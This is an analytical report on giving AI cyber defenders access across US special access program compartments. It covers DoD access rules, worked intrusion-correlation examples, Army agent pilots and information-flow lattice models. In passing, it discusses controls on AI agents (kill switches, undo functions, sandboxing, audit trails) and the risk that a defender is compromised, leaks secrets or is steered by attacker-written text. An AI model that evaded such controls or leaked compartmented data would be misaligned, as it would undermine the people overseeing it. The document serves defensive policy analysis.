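# Need-to-know compartments and network-wide visibility for AI cyber defenders

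## Compartments, need-to-know and what a network defender looks at

An AI defender is an AI system that searches a computer network's security data for intruders and may also act on the network to stop them. It reads telemetry, the records that machines produce about their own activity, such as logins, processes started and network connections. In principle, the more of a network's telemetry it can read, the better its chance of following an intruder from one machine to the next. Classified programs, by contrast, restrict what each person can read. Under the need-to-know rule, a person must have both a clearance and an assigned task that requires the particular information. Governments apply the rule through compartments, which are bodies of classified information open only to people individually admitted to them.

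Suppose an AI defender monitors one secret program on a network that carries several. Late one night, an engineer's account logs in from a workstation it has never used before and connects to an unfamiliar server, which belongs to a second program. The server's logs would help determine whether the engineer also works on that program or someone has stolen the password. But nobody who runs the defender has access to the second program. The government may be unwilling to confirm to them that it exists, and even refusing their request for the logs would reveal something about it.

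Most public evidence on how governments handle this conflict is American, and the rules below come from the US Department of Defense.

### Levels, compartments and special access programs

The United States ranks classified information by the harm its disclosure could do. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets three levels: Confidential for information whose disclosure could cause damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance makes its holder eligible to read documents up to a given level, but the holder still needs a reason to read any one of them.

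Compartments divide classified information further, across classification levels. The best-known system is the intelligence agencies' sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which covers intelligence sources, methods and analysis. The agencies keep SCI in formal control systems under the Director of National Intelligence. The military counterpart is the special access program (SAP). The Department of Defense's governing instruction, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), defines a SAP as a system of security measures stricter than the information's classification level would normally require. The department's companion directive, *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), reserves SAPs for information under exceptional threat that ordinary protection cannot cover, and for cases where a statute requires them.

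The department arranges its SAPs as a tree. Umbrellas, which group similar programs, are at the top, with compartments below them and sub-compartments below those. Every node of the tree counts as a SAP, though some exist only to organise the others and protect no secrets of their own.

For a network defender, it matters more whether a program's existence is secret. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, the existence of an acknowledged special access program (SAP) is openly acknowledged, while its technologies, materials or techniques stay classified. Only authorised people may know that an unacknowledged SAP exists. A few unacknowledged SAPs are also "waived", meaning the Secretary of Defense has lifted the normal reporting to Congress. By default, access on the defence and intelligence committees is then limited to the chair, the ranking member, the staff directors and one security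 manager.

Program names are also protected. Under the 2013 edition of the instruction, which the current one replaced, the Department of Defense gave every SAP an unclassified nickname and let the responsible program office decide whether to add a classified codeword. If an administrator names a server or folder after the codeword, every log that records that name contains a classified word.

### Who decides that someone needs to know

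Under the Department of Defense's instruction, a person who already has access to a SAP nominates a candidate and makes the case for need-to-know to an access approval authority, an official designated by the responsible part of the department. The candidate must hold a current Secret or Top Secret clearance, have an acceptable background investigation or be under continuous vetting, accept the possibility of a random counterintelligence polygraph, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Department of Defense's directive limits access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary" and requires that the candidate contribute to running or overseeing the program.

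In the example of the odd login, this procedure fails at the first step, because nobody in the first program can nominate an analyst to the second. If the second program is unacknowledged, nobody in the first knows there is anyone to ask. The nomination would have to come from the second program, where nobody has yet seen anything wrong.

The department's central SAP office keeps a single repository of who has access to which program, so an official there could check whether the engineer belongs to both. But this check depends on a person, and an intruder at night may act before anyone can do it.

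How broadly officials interpret "need" depends on the kind of program. The Department of Defense's instruction distinguishes Joint Force Integration SAPs, which are meant to be shared fairly widely among the department's forces, from Strategic Enabler SAPs, which are meant to be shared less. For a Joint Force Integration SAP, approval can be given at the lowest practical level of the organisation, and the official considers whether the candidate could help separate but related programs work together. For a Strategic Enabler SAP, the official is not allowed to consider this, and the decision stays with the program manager or the component's SAP office. A security team that asks for a view of several programs because attackers cross between them is making something close to a collaboration argument. For a Strategic Enabler SAP, the team would probably have to show that defending that particular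 program depends on its access.

Some people do have broad access. Someone with access to a special access program (SAP) also has access to everything beneath it in the hierarchy, unless the director of the central office makes an exception. Each year the director also asks the Deputy Secretary of Defense to approve a list of posts whose holders have access to all of the department's SAPs. The Department of Defense's directive also provides for a process that lets certain specialists support all SAPs without a detailed briefing on each one, using the level of information their duties require. Its examples are auditors, polygraph examiners, joint inspectors and the teams that carry out technical security countermeasures, such as sweeps for hidden listening devices. The list is open-ended, and although it doesn't mention network monitoring, the countermeasures teams do similar work. This process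 is the closest thing in the two documents to a precedent for a defender that works across programs.

These access requirements all assume a human being. The Department of Defense's instruction defines the "individual" who receives access as government, contractor or consultant personnel, and an AI model can't take a polygraph or sign an agreement. For software, an authorising official instead approves an information system to handle a given set of programs, and technical rules then govern what each account and process on that system may do.

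### What the security guide requires of accounts and logs

Those technical rules are in the Department of Defense's *Joint Special Access Program (SAP) Implementation Guide (JSIG)* (2016). It is hard to establish which edition applies today. The public text dates from April 2016 and required the department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current after five years. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) still makes the guide "or its successor" the baseline for every SAP information system, and requires the department's chief information officer to review it every year. A newer edition may well circulate inside the department, so the 2016 text is good evidence of the general approach but weaker evidence of any particular setting.

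The guide adapts a general government catalogue of security controls. Each control has a core requirement and a set of enhancements that look optional, and officials choose and adjust them to suit the system. In 2016 the Department of Defense removed that discretion for three of them: explicit authorisation for access to security functions, the replacement of unsupported components, and the encryption of stored data. Only one senior official in each component of the Department can waive these, and that official cannot delegate the power. The preface gives two reasons for the change, which bear directly on AI defenders. SAP networks could "no longer rely on physical isolation" as their main protection, and senior leaders would no longer accept the risk of losing data in bulk.

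Least privilege is the control that applies most directly to an AI defender. Under the Department of Defense's guide, users get only the access that their assigned tasks require, and so do "processes acting on behalf of users", which include an AI defender. Under one enhancement, software should not run with higher privileges than the person running it, because that person would gain the extra privileges indirectly. If a defender reads the logs of five programs and draws on all of them to answer an analyst admitted to only one, the analyst has in effect joined the other four. The guide allows exceptions for software that needs elevated privileges by design, and its example is the Unix tool for changing passwords. An exception for an assistant that answers questions in free text would be much harder to write, because the password tool does only one narrow thing.

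A privileged account is one that can change systems, security settings or other users' access. The guide instructs organisations to keep such accounts to the "absolute minimum number" needed to manage the system, and not every holder should get full control. Administrators use a separate, unprivileged account for ordinary work. The organisation reviews their privileges at least once a year. People from outside the organisation may not hold privileged access, which is relevant to any company that hopes to run an AI defender as a remote service.

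For separation of duties, the Department of Defense's guide calls, at a minimum, for different people to administer systems and audit functions, so that no one can do harm and then alter the record without an accomplice. Security staff who manage access rights should not manage the audit trail either. An AI defender that can both disable accounts and change what the logs record would combine these roles. The rule still allows the defender to read the logs.

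Each log record must include at least the user's identity, the type of event, whether it succeeded, the date and time, the workstation, what initiated and completed the action, and whether the access was remote. Systems may also record network addresses, file names and the full text of privileged commands. The guide lists access to audit logs as an example of something to restrict to security auditors. Reviewers check the records at least weekly and report their findings to named roles, which may include the system's owner, its security manager and the program security officer. If an organisation is not allowed to review its own records, another body with the authority can do so. Intrusions can move faster than a weekly review, which helps to explain the appeal of software that monitors logs continuously.

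Two enhancements in the guide's catalogue support a wide view. One describes the central review of records from many components, and the other describes correlating records across separate stores to gain "organization-wide situational awareness". Neither grants access to another program, and the guide's rules on moving data show how seriously the Department of Defense takes that boundary. If one Top Secret system holds programs A, B and C and another holds A, B and J, the department treats a transfer from the first to the second as a transfer from high to low, as if the file were going from Top Secret to Secret, because the receiving system is not authorized for C. Such a transfer needs a documented mission justification, a list of forbidden keywords that the program security officer has approved, a specialist who knows the program and ensures that the file contains none of its secrets, and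 a log entry naming everyone involved.

Transfers in the other direction face lighter rules. To move a file onto a system that holds all of the sender's programs and some more, staff log it, scan it twice for malware and check that the high side cannot write to the transfer medium. Automated guards, which are hardware or software that checks what may pass between networks with different labels, can replace some of this manual work once an official has approved each one for the place where it will be used. A central defender could gather logs from many programs under the lighter rules, but it would face the heavier ones every time it reported its findings to a single program.

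A smaller obstacle is that the guide accepts time stamps precise only to the minute. An analyst merging the records of two programs may therefore be unable to tell which of two events came first, and analysts often need that order to distinguish a login with a stolen password from a legitimate one.

### What the telemetry gives away

Security teams draw on several kinds of data, and each exposes a secret program in its own way.

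| Kind of data | What it contains | What it can reveal about a program |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint records | Processes started, commands typed, files opened and devices attached on each machine | The specialist software in use, project names in file paths, the stage the work has reached |
| Identity logs | Who logged in, when, from which machine and with what privileges | The staff list, and who belongs to two programs at once |
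| Network flows | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much, without the content | Partner sites and suppliers, a burst of activity before a test, a server that officially does not exist |
| Packet contents | The transmitted data itself, where encryption does not hide it | Anything the program sends, including documents and measurements |
| Source code | Program text, configuration, comments and the history of changes | How a system works, where its limits lie, which flaws nobody has fixed yet |

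Read as a scale from harmless to dangerous, the table is roughly right for an acknowledged program. Outsiders already know the program exists, so a record that two of its servers exchanged forty megabytes reveals little, while its source code could reveal nearly everything. For an unacknowledged program, the order can reverse. A single flow record showing a connection to a facility with no known purpose may do more harm than a page of code that could belong to any project. Records that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined, which is known as the compilation problem.

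So a promise to share "only the metadata" does not solve the problem. One of the information-flow enhancements in the Department of Defense's guide has systems filter metadata as strictly as the content it describes when data passes between security domains. If traffic between two machines is encrypted, there is also the choice of whether to decrypt it for the defender. To read packet contents, the defender needs a point on the network where they are decrypted, and that point then holds in readable form what the program encrypted.

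The kinds of data also have different uses. Identity logs and flows show movement between machines, which is what the defender in the example needs. Endpoint records show what an intruder did after reaching a machine. Source code is useful for finding weaknesses before an attacker does, but seldom for catching an intruder during an attack. The search for weaknesses can often wait for somebody with the right access.

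To judge the odd login, the defender needs only a user name, a workstation, a time, and whether that account normally connects from there. The minimal audit record that the guide requires from the second program would be enough. But confirming that the login is normal would reveal to the first program that its engineer also works for another program. If the second program is unacknowledged, even that may be more than anyone is allowed to disclose.

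### Reading, acting and the difference an agent makes

Read access lets a defender see data, while action rights let it change systems, for example by isolating a machine, disabling an account or rewriting a firewall rule. A defender that can only read can still leak a secret, and a leak can't be undone. A defender with action rights can halt a program's work. Staff can usually reverse that, but an outage in the middle of a weapons test may still do serious harm.

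Access to information and the power to act can exist separately. A monitoring system might read everything but only be able to raise an alert. A response tool might carry out an order to cut machine 14 off the network without any information about what the machine does or why anyone suspects it. The second arrangement suits compartments rather well, but the tool cannot judge what its order will break.

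The Department of Defense's guide contains most of the terms needed for this split. Under one enhancement, organisations specify which actions each process, role or user that handles audit information may take, with reading, writing, executing, appending and deleting as separate permissions. Explicit authorisation for security functions, one of the three requirements that officials may not remove, covers creating accounts, configuring access rights and setting the parameters of intrusion detection. It also covers access to "security-relevant information" such as firewall rules and access control lists, so some reading needs explicit approval too. In practice, reading is even harder to separate from acting, because the software that collects endpoint records commonly runs with high privileges so that it can see what other programs are doing. An installation that its owners think of as read-only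 may therefore use an account that could do much more.

Conventional detection tools fit these rules fairly easily. They compare incoming records with fixed signatures, or with a statistical model of normal behaviour, and raise an alert when something matches or stands out. Engineers decide beforehand which feeds a tool receives, so an official can check that list against the task and approve it.

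An AI agent chooses its next step as it goes. Given the odd login, an agent built on a language model might query the identity log, notice an unfamiliar server name, search for that name in file shares and old trouble tickets, read the configuration files it finds there, and then propose disabling the account or, if it has permission, disable it. Good human investigators work this way, and it is why people want such a system, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand what the agent will need to read. Least privilege ties access to an assigned task, and the task "find out what happened" has no clear limit. The operators can grant wide access at the start and accept that most of it will go unused, or they can make the agent ask each time it reaches a boundary, which brings back the delay and the question of whom to ask.

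An agent that reads free text also reads whatever an attacker has written there, and it may carry what it learns from one investigation into the next. Carrying information over in this way is hard to reconcile with the rules on accidental exposure. When a person sees SAP information without authorisation, the Department of Defense's manual requires staff to report the incident within 24 hours. Security officers then interview the person to find out how much they saw, and anyone who holds a clearance must sign an inadvertent disclosure statement. If the agent in the example follows the server's name into the second program's records, the officers have nobody to interview. They would have to search the agent's working memory, saved notes, activity logs and every answer it has since given to an analyst, and they could do that only if they had access to the second program themselves.

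## The case for a defender that sees the whole network

Supporters of network-wide access argue that an intruder with a stolen password can go wherever the network's connections lead, without being approved for each program. If the defender must stop at each program's boundary, the compartments that protect secrets also help the intruder avoid detection. Supporters also see broad access as consistent with the need-to-know rule, because a defender whose task is to find intruders who move between programs needs records from every program they might enter.

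### One theft in four logs

Suppose three secret programs, A, B and C, share a network and a server that distributes their software updates. An intruder wants files from Program C but has only a password from Program A. Program B has an encrypted link to a contractor's plant, where the intruder already controls a machine. Stealing the files leaves four records.

| When | Where the record is | What it shows | The ordinary explanation |
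|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 23:40 | Program A | An engineer's account logs in from a workstation it has never used | The engineer is working late at a colleague's desk |
| Monday, 23:52 | Update server | The same account opens a session on the server | Engineers from every program fetch software there |
| Wednesday, 02:10 | Program B | The update server's own account adds one address to the list that the contractor link may reach | The server makes small changes to Program B's machines most weeks |
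| Every night for the next 30 days | Program C | A file server sends 40 megabytes to the update server | Machines send it diagnostic reports of about that size |

The analysts in each program would be right to ignore the record they have. Program B's analysts see a change made by a trusted server account, with no person's name attached, and Program C's see a small transfer to a machine that belongs on the network. Even a search for the engineer's name across every program would stop at the update server, because the intruder switched accounts there. Only the server's own log shows the switch. It records that the engineer's account opened the file that holds the server's password six minutes after logging in.

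A defender that reads all four logs can trace the route from the stolen password to the contractor's plant. The intruder takes 1.2 gigabytes over the month, but the defender can trace the route early because three of the four records exist before the first file leaves Program C.

An invented example illustrates how much joining the records could help. Suppose the chance that such a theft is under way in a given week is one in 100,000, and that each record is twenty times as likely during a theft as at any other time. An analyst with one record should put the chance of a theft at about one in 5,000, which is too low to justify waking anyone. With the first two records, the chance is about one in 250, and with three it is about one in 13. Adding the first night's transfer raises it to roughly 60 percent.

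That multiplication assumes that the innocent explanations are unrelated, and often they aren't. An engineer who joins a project shared by all three programs and the contractor might produce the same four records in a week. Also, if each of the four places produces 300 mildly odd records a week, there are about eight billion ways to pick one from each, and some combinations will resemble a theft by chance. So the defender needs evidence that connects the records, such as a shared machine or a password file opened shortly before someone uses the password. This evidence is often in routine entries that would never trigger an alert, which is the main reason supporters want the raw logs.

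Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network infrastructure, and also commands the Pentagon's cyber defence force. He made a similar point at a conference in September 2026, saying that attackers with AI can chain "relatively seemingly insignificant vulnerabilities" into an effective attack, as DefenseScoop reported in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026).

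### The Australian scenarios

In May 2026 Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published a fairly close description of such a defender in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*. In one scenario, a red team (staff who attack their own organisation to test it) gives an AI model the organisation's system architecture, identity relationships and vulnerability data. The team also gives the model "relatively broad permissions" so that it can correlate findings across the network, applications and access controls. Over time the model links a harmless-looking misconfiguration, some excessive permissions and a minor software flaw into a route an attacker could use to gain privileges and move between machines.

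In a second scenario, a security operations centre uses AI to sort alerts from identity, endpoint, network and cloud telemetry. The system correlates several kinds of network record, tracks how people use privileged access, and passes the most serious incidents to analysts. In a third, an AI tool reviews each change to an organisation's source code and catches user input that the program stores without proper checks. The tool needs only the code it is reviewing, so this scenario lends little support to the argument for network-wide visibility.

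The agency invented all three scenarios and gave no measurements for them. It was also writing for organisations in general, and in the same guidance it advises them to restrict the data AI systems can access, give AI tools minimal privileges, and allow only autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. The red-team scenario fits that advice only if "broad" means broad read access for a stated purpose. The scenario would have another drawback on a classified network, because a list of working attack routes through several secret programs would be among the most sensitive documents there.

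### What counts as normal

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that defenders learn baselines (models of normal behaviour), especially for identity, privileged access and remote access. Baselines are hard to learn within a small program because unusual but innocent events seldom happen there.

Suppose a program of 30 people has logs covering 100 nights, or 3,000 person-nights, with no late logins from an unfamiliar workstation. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that has not occurred in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Here that limit is one in 1,000, so the program might still expect an innocent case every 33 nights or so, and the first such login proves little. If a network of 3,000 people went the same 100 nights without one, the limit would fall to one in 100,000. At that rate, the small program should expect an innocent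 case only about once in nine years, so such a login would justify a telephone call.

The gain depends on the programs being alike. Engineers who run weapons tests at night don't behave like accountants, and a defender using one pooled baseline could flag the engineers' ordinary work as suspicious or miss an accountant who starts working at night. The defender can correct for this by keeping a separate baseline for each group and using data from other groups where a group has too little of its own, but it then has to know which people do similar work, which is also sensitive information in a secret program.

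### Why speed strengthens the argument

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* that, by July 2026, researchers had found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that AI shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers exploit it. Stanton said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists, had grown tenfold.

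Delays in getting access do more harm when the attacker is faster. In the worked example, a defender that started in Program A would have to ask the update server's staff for access, then Program B, then Program C. If each took four hours to answer, the defender would not see the whole attack for twelve hours. That delay would matter little if the theft took a month, but an AI agent that completed the same steps in an afternoon would have taken the files before the last answer arrived.

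This is a strong argument for settling access before an attack starts, but a weaker one for total access, since a program could also arrange in advance to answer a few narrow questions automatically. Supporters reply that the questions only come up during the investigation.

### Project Griffin

The US Army is already paying for a pilot along these lines. In April 2026 it gathered technology executives for a tabletop exercise about an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis with continuous cyberattacks. Officials asked the companies how to respond to thousands of autonomous attacks at once. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, warned afterwards that the Army would fall further behind than it believed if AI merely augmented human defenders. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically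 to Cyber Threats* (2026) says officials chose three areas of work from about twenty possible capabilities, and Project Griffin was the first.

Griffin's central component is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. IRON is meant to take in security alerts from many sources in near real time, separate real threats from false alarms, and respond through the Army's existing security tools, such as by isolating a machine or blocking traffic. The Army wants this because its sensors produce more data than human analysts can process in time, according to the solicitation summary reprinted in *Army seeks Project Griffin* (Intelligence Community News, 2026).

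Several controls come with it, as DefenseScoop described in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026):

- Administrators set, adjust and audit confidence thresholds, which determine how strong a response the system may make.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds.
- An undo function reverses commands that the agents have triggered.
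- An automatic audit trail covers every action, in the form of service tickets.

The commands fall into seven functions, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to the patching of vulnerabilities.

The thresholds connect Griffin to the correlation argument. In the worked example, the confidence of a defender confined to one program would never rise above one in 5,000, which is too low to act on under any sensible threshold. With wider visibility, the same software could become confident enough to reasonably block the contractor link.

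However, the kill switch and the undo function apply only to action rights, and neither can reverse a leak. The audit trail could even spread secrets, because a ticket that explains why the agent isolated a server in Program B contains information about Program B.

The Army announced the awards in late October. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reported that Amazon Web Services and the technology contractor World Wide Technology had won work worth a combined $2.6 million, and that more than a hundred companies had applied. The sum is small for a military network project, and the pilot is only weeks old, so it is evidence of what the Army wants but not yet of whether the approach works.

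### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command is also building agents itself. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington with about ten people, who within about 45 days had produced agents that follow human work routines. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" at work, and its teams were searching the department's network every day, Eubank said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). The command avoids commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

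By October the task force had mapped out a full Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), each agent trains for the same work role as a human and operates in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before its supervisors let it into the Army's network. They then gradually loosen its restrictions. Eubank said no agent had yet strayed. He also said one agent had finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). Without knowing what the task was, outsiders can't tell how much of that gain would carry over to catching intruders.

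Under Eubank's approach, people still make all the decisions about risk, and a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised. This is more cautious than the case for a network-wide defender requires. An agent that has a human's work role could have the same access as a human, and a human network analyst would still need admission to each special access program (SAP).

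The Army has a pool of data that a broad defender could use. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes Gabriel Nimbus, a single platform that Army Cyber Command uses to defend networks, hunt intruders and monitor its own users. The command has added an AI workflow engine and a chat interface, so operators can query the data in ordinary language. An officer on the project said this lets one analyst do the work of many. If so, a broad AI defender might reduce the number of people who need wide access, which would answer one of the traditional objections to such a defender.

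### Standard architecture and zero trust

DISA's director, Stanton, wants the military to standardize its networks. In November 2026 he argued that it must conduct cyber defence "agentically" to keep pace with attackers, but that it can't safely automate changes on networks as complex and varied as its present ones. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports his call for a standard architecture, with "full visibility of the data" and tight controls wherever data cross a unit's boundary. In September he had also said that nobody would release an agent onto his network without understanding what it was doing, since a careless configuration change could cut off an infantryman under fire.

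His plans rest on zero trust, an approach to security that treats the network as if an attacker were already inside. On an older network, a user who had logged in could often move around freely. Under zero trust, each time someone requests a file or a service, software checks the account, the condition of the device and whether the request fits the person's usual behaviour. An enforcement point then allows or blocks the request. Users have less access, but the checking software needs constant records of what they and their machines do. The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) therefore combine least privilege with continuous monitoring, "unified analytics" and automated responses that use AI. The department has given itself until September 30, 2027, the end of its fiscal year, to reach its first target level.

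Supporters of a broad defender can fairly cite zero trust as official acceptance that tighter limits on users call for more monitoring. But zero trust doesn't specify how much one monitor should see. Three programs could satisfy most of its principles with each checking only its own records, and the theft in the example would still cross between them.

Federal logging rules offer limited help. In August 2021, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-21-31, which set logging standards for federal agencies and required them to give relevant logs to the government's cyber security agency and the FBI on request. It is unclear whether the memorandum still applies unchanged in December 2026. But the office's authority over agencies' computer security does not generally extend to national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks.

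It is also unclear whether the Army and DISA plans reach the most secret programs. Griffin covers "the Army's portion" of the department's information network. Eubank spoke in August of hunting across the department's network, and in October of the Army's part of it. Stanton is responsible for defending SIPRNet, the military's main network for Secret information, so his remarks do concern at least one classified network. Neither the summary of the Griffin solicitation nor the two generals' reported remarks mention SAPs. Extending the plans to those programs would require separate approval under the rules that govern their systems.

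### User activity monitoring as a precedent

Classified networks already have one form of broad monitoring. *Executive Order 13587* (2011) requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run a program to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who misuse their access. The order covers all users of those networks and all the classified information on them. President Obama's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) then required agencies to monitor employees' use of classified networks and to "centrally analyze" information about threats. The Department of Defense's insider threat instruction, *DoDI 5205.16* (2024), still relied on those standards.

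This monitoring goes much deeper than the telemetry in the worked example. A 2014 directive defines user activity monitoring as the ability to observe and record what a person does, at any time, on any device that accesses US government information. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) lists the directive's five minimum capabilities. Agencies must be able to record keystrokes, capture the full content of applications such as email and chat, take images of the screen, track documents even after someone renames or moves them, and attribute all of it to a particular user. The results should feed a system that looks for anomalous behaviour. A screen image from Program C shows the secret itself, while a flow record shows only that 40 megabytes moved. If the government accepts screen capture, supporters can ask why it should refuse to give an AI defender flow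 records.

The precedent is good evidence that secrecy doesn't rule out intrusive monitoring, but weaker evidence for letting a single reader see everything. The 2011 executive order makes each agency responsible for its own program, and the interagency bodies it created may not examine an agency's systems without first consulting that agency's head. A checklist from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2021), calls for agencies to monitor all their classified networks but also to limit who can see the methods and results. The order also leaves the requirements of Executive Order 13526 unchanged, including those on special access programs, so a right to collect records inside such a program does not give analysts outside it a right to read them.

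## The case for keeping the defender inside compartments

Supporters of compartments plan for the possibility that the defender itself will fail. An intruder might take control of it, a bug might make it send files to the wrong place, or an administrator might leak what it collects, as people with broad accounts have done before. They want any such failure to affect only one program.

### Limiting what one betrayal can cost

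This position is based on the principle of least privilege, which the Department of Defense's guide applies to both people and software. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles and gives the military's need-to-know rule as an example. The main reason it gives for the principle is that limiting privileges limits the damage from an accident or error. Doing so also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

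Suppose ten secret programs share a network, and any defender has a 1 percent chance each year of falling under an enemy's control. A single defender that reads everything would lose all ten programs about once a century. With ten separate defenders, one for each program, the chance of losing at least one program in a given year rises to nearly 10 percent. Either way, the average loss is one program every ten years. But if the separate defenders' failures were unrelated, they would almost never lose all ten programs at once.

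On these numbers, separate defenders are worth having only if losing ten programs at once is more than ten times as bad as losing one. It probably is, because a government that loses one program can fall back on the others, while an enemy who reads all ten also learns how they fit together. A single defender would also attract more attackers, so its risk of compromise is probably higher than 1 percent. But this argument assumes that failures are unrelated, which is its weak point. Ten copies of one AI model share its flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

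Supporters of broad access reply that the defender's job requires it, but a job as wide as "protect the network" would justify any access. Supporters of compartments would rather split the job, with one defender for each program. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so their paper doesn't settle the dispute. They wrote that if a design violates a principle, its builders should review it carefully to make sure they have dealt with any resulting trouble or that it doesn't matter. Their standard allows a defender with broad access, but its supporters have to justify it.

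The same paper's less famous principle of "least common mechanism" may be harder to satisfy. The principle is that designers should minimise the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, because any shared mechanism is a possible path for information between them. Saltzer and Schroeder add that somebody must certify such a mechanism to the satisfaction of every user. For a defender that covers ten programs, ten sets of security officials would have to accept the model, and probably each later update.

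### The label rules

In the early 1970s two researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, worked out how a shared computer could enforce this kind of separation. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a general mathematical model, which they extended in later volumes. In the form engineers now use, every file and every running program has a label, consisting of a classification level and a set of compartments. One label covers another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. The model then has two rules:

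- **Read rule:** a program may read a file only if the program's label covers the file's label.
- **Write rule:** a program may write to a file only if the file's label covers the program's label.

The read rule is an ordinary clearance check. The write rule looks stranger because it stops a Top Secret program from writing to an unclassified file but lets an unclassified program write to a Top Secret one. Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, explained that a program that can read a secret file while writing to a less secret one might copy the secret across. The second file's label would then be wrong, and the system could no longer control who reads the secret.

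Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) illustrates the danger with three users. Tom has a private file that he lets Dick read but not Harry. Dick is honest, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor quietly copies Tom's file to a place where Harry can read it. Checking who opens Tom's file wouldn't help, because Dick has permission. If Tom and Dick work at the Secret level and Harry has no clearance, the write rule stops the copying, because a program running with a Secret label can't create an unclassified file.

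The write rule applies to programs but not to people, because the government trusts a cleared person to keep secrets out of an unclassified letter but doesn't know what may be hidden in the software that person uses. An AI defender is also software, and its owners can't predict its behaviour as well as they can a text editor's.

Denning generalized the rules in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). She showed that under reasonable assumptions labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a smallest label that covers both, called their join, and a largest label that both cover, called their meet. When a program combines data with different labels, the result takes their join. For compartments, the join is the union of the two sets, so anything a program derives from both {A} and {B} data belongs in {A, B}.

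### A defender labelled {A, B}

Suppose two programs, A and B, have the same classification level and differ only in their compartments. Officials want one defender to search both programs' logs, so they give it the label {A, B}.

| Place on the network | Its label | Can the defender read it? | Can the defender write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A's logs and machines | {A} | Yes | No, because {A} lacks B |
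| Program B's logs and machines | {B} | Yes | No, because {B} lacks A |
| A joint incident file | {A, B} | Yes | Yes |
| A file that also covers Program C | {A, B, C} | No, because {A, B} lacks C | Yes |

The defender can follow an intruder from one program to the other and write a full report, but only people admitted to both programs may read it. The defender can't alert Program A's own analysts. It also can't isolate one of Program A's machines, because a command that changes something in A counts as writing to A.

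No other label would solve this. Denning showed that a program's label must cover the join of everything it reads, while the meet of everything it writes to must cover the program's label. For a defender that reads and writes in both programs, that means:

{A} ∪ {B} ⊆ label ⊆ {A} ∩ {B}

The left side is {A, B} and the right side is the empty set, so the label would have to contain both compartments and also contain neither, which is impossible.

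Shortening an alert doesn't stop it from leaking information between compartments. Suppose the defender sends Program A only the words "isolate machine 14", and only when Program B's logs show an intrusion. Program A's staff can learn something about Program B from the order or from its absence. Denning called this an implicit flow. In her example, a program sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero. Anyone who knows that *b* started at some other value can look at it afterwards and tell whether *a* was zero, even if the program never changed *b*. Likewise, if Program A's analysts know that an intrusion in Program B always produces an order, they can infer from a night without orders that the defender has found no intrusion there.

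Someone admitted to both programs can get around the problem within the rules by reading the defender's report, logging in again with Program A's label alone, and isolating the machine. But few people belong to any given pair of secret programs, and one of them would have to be available when the intruder reached the update server at 23:52 on a Monday.

The other option is to exempt the defender from the write rule. In 1974 Bell defined "trusted" programs, which the rule doesn't bind once someone has shown that they won't mix information in the way it guards against. Showing this is feasible for a small program that does one fixed thing, but it hardly makes sense for an AI defender, whose purpose is to use Program B's records to reach conclusions about Program A. Sandhu describes a related case, a sanitising program that all data must pass through before moving to a lower label, and says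 that designers typically treat such cases as exceptions outside the lattice.

The conflict is therefore about policy as well as engineering. With good engineering, a defender could send Program A only the words "isolate machine 14", but an official responsible for Program B's secrets has to decide whether Program A's staff may learn even that much about Program B. The official has to make that decision, probably before any attack begins, and take the blame if it turns out badly. The Department of Defense's transfer rules, with their written justifications and forbidden keywords, already require such decisions for individual files.

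### When harmless logs add up to a secret

The label rules also leave a gap for a defender that pools logs. In the lattice, the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified, however much the records reveal together. US classification rules are stricter. Under a NASA regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, a compilation of unclassified items may be classified if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items don't reveal.

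A hypothetical defence contractor has three unclassified systems. The travel system shows six engineers flying to the same airfield on 12 March. The purchasing system shows an order for a fuel that only one type of engine burns. The help desk system shows a request for a temporary network connection for a hangar at that airfield until 15 March. A clerk who works with only one of these systems learns nothing secret, but someone who reads all three can work out where and when a secret engine test will take place.

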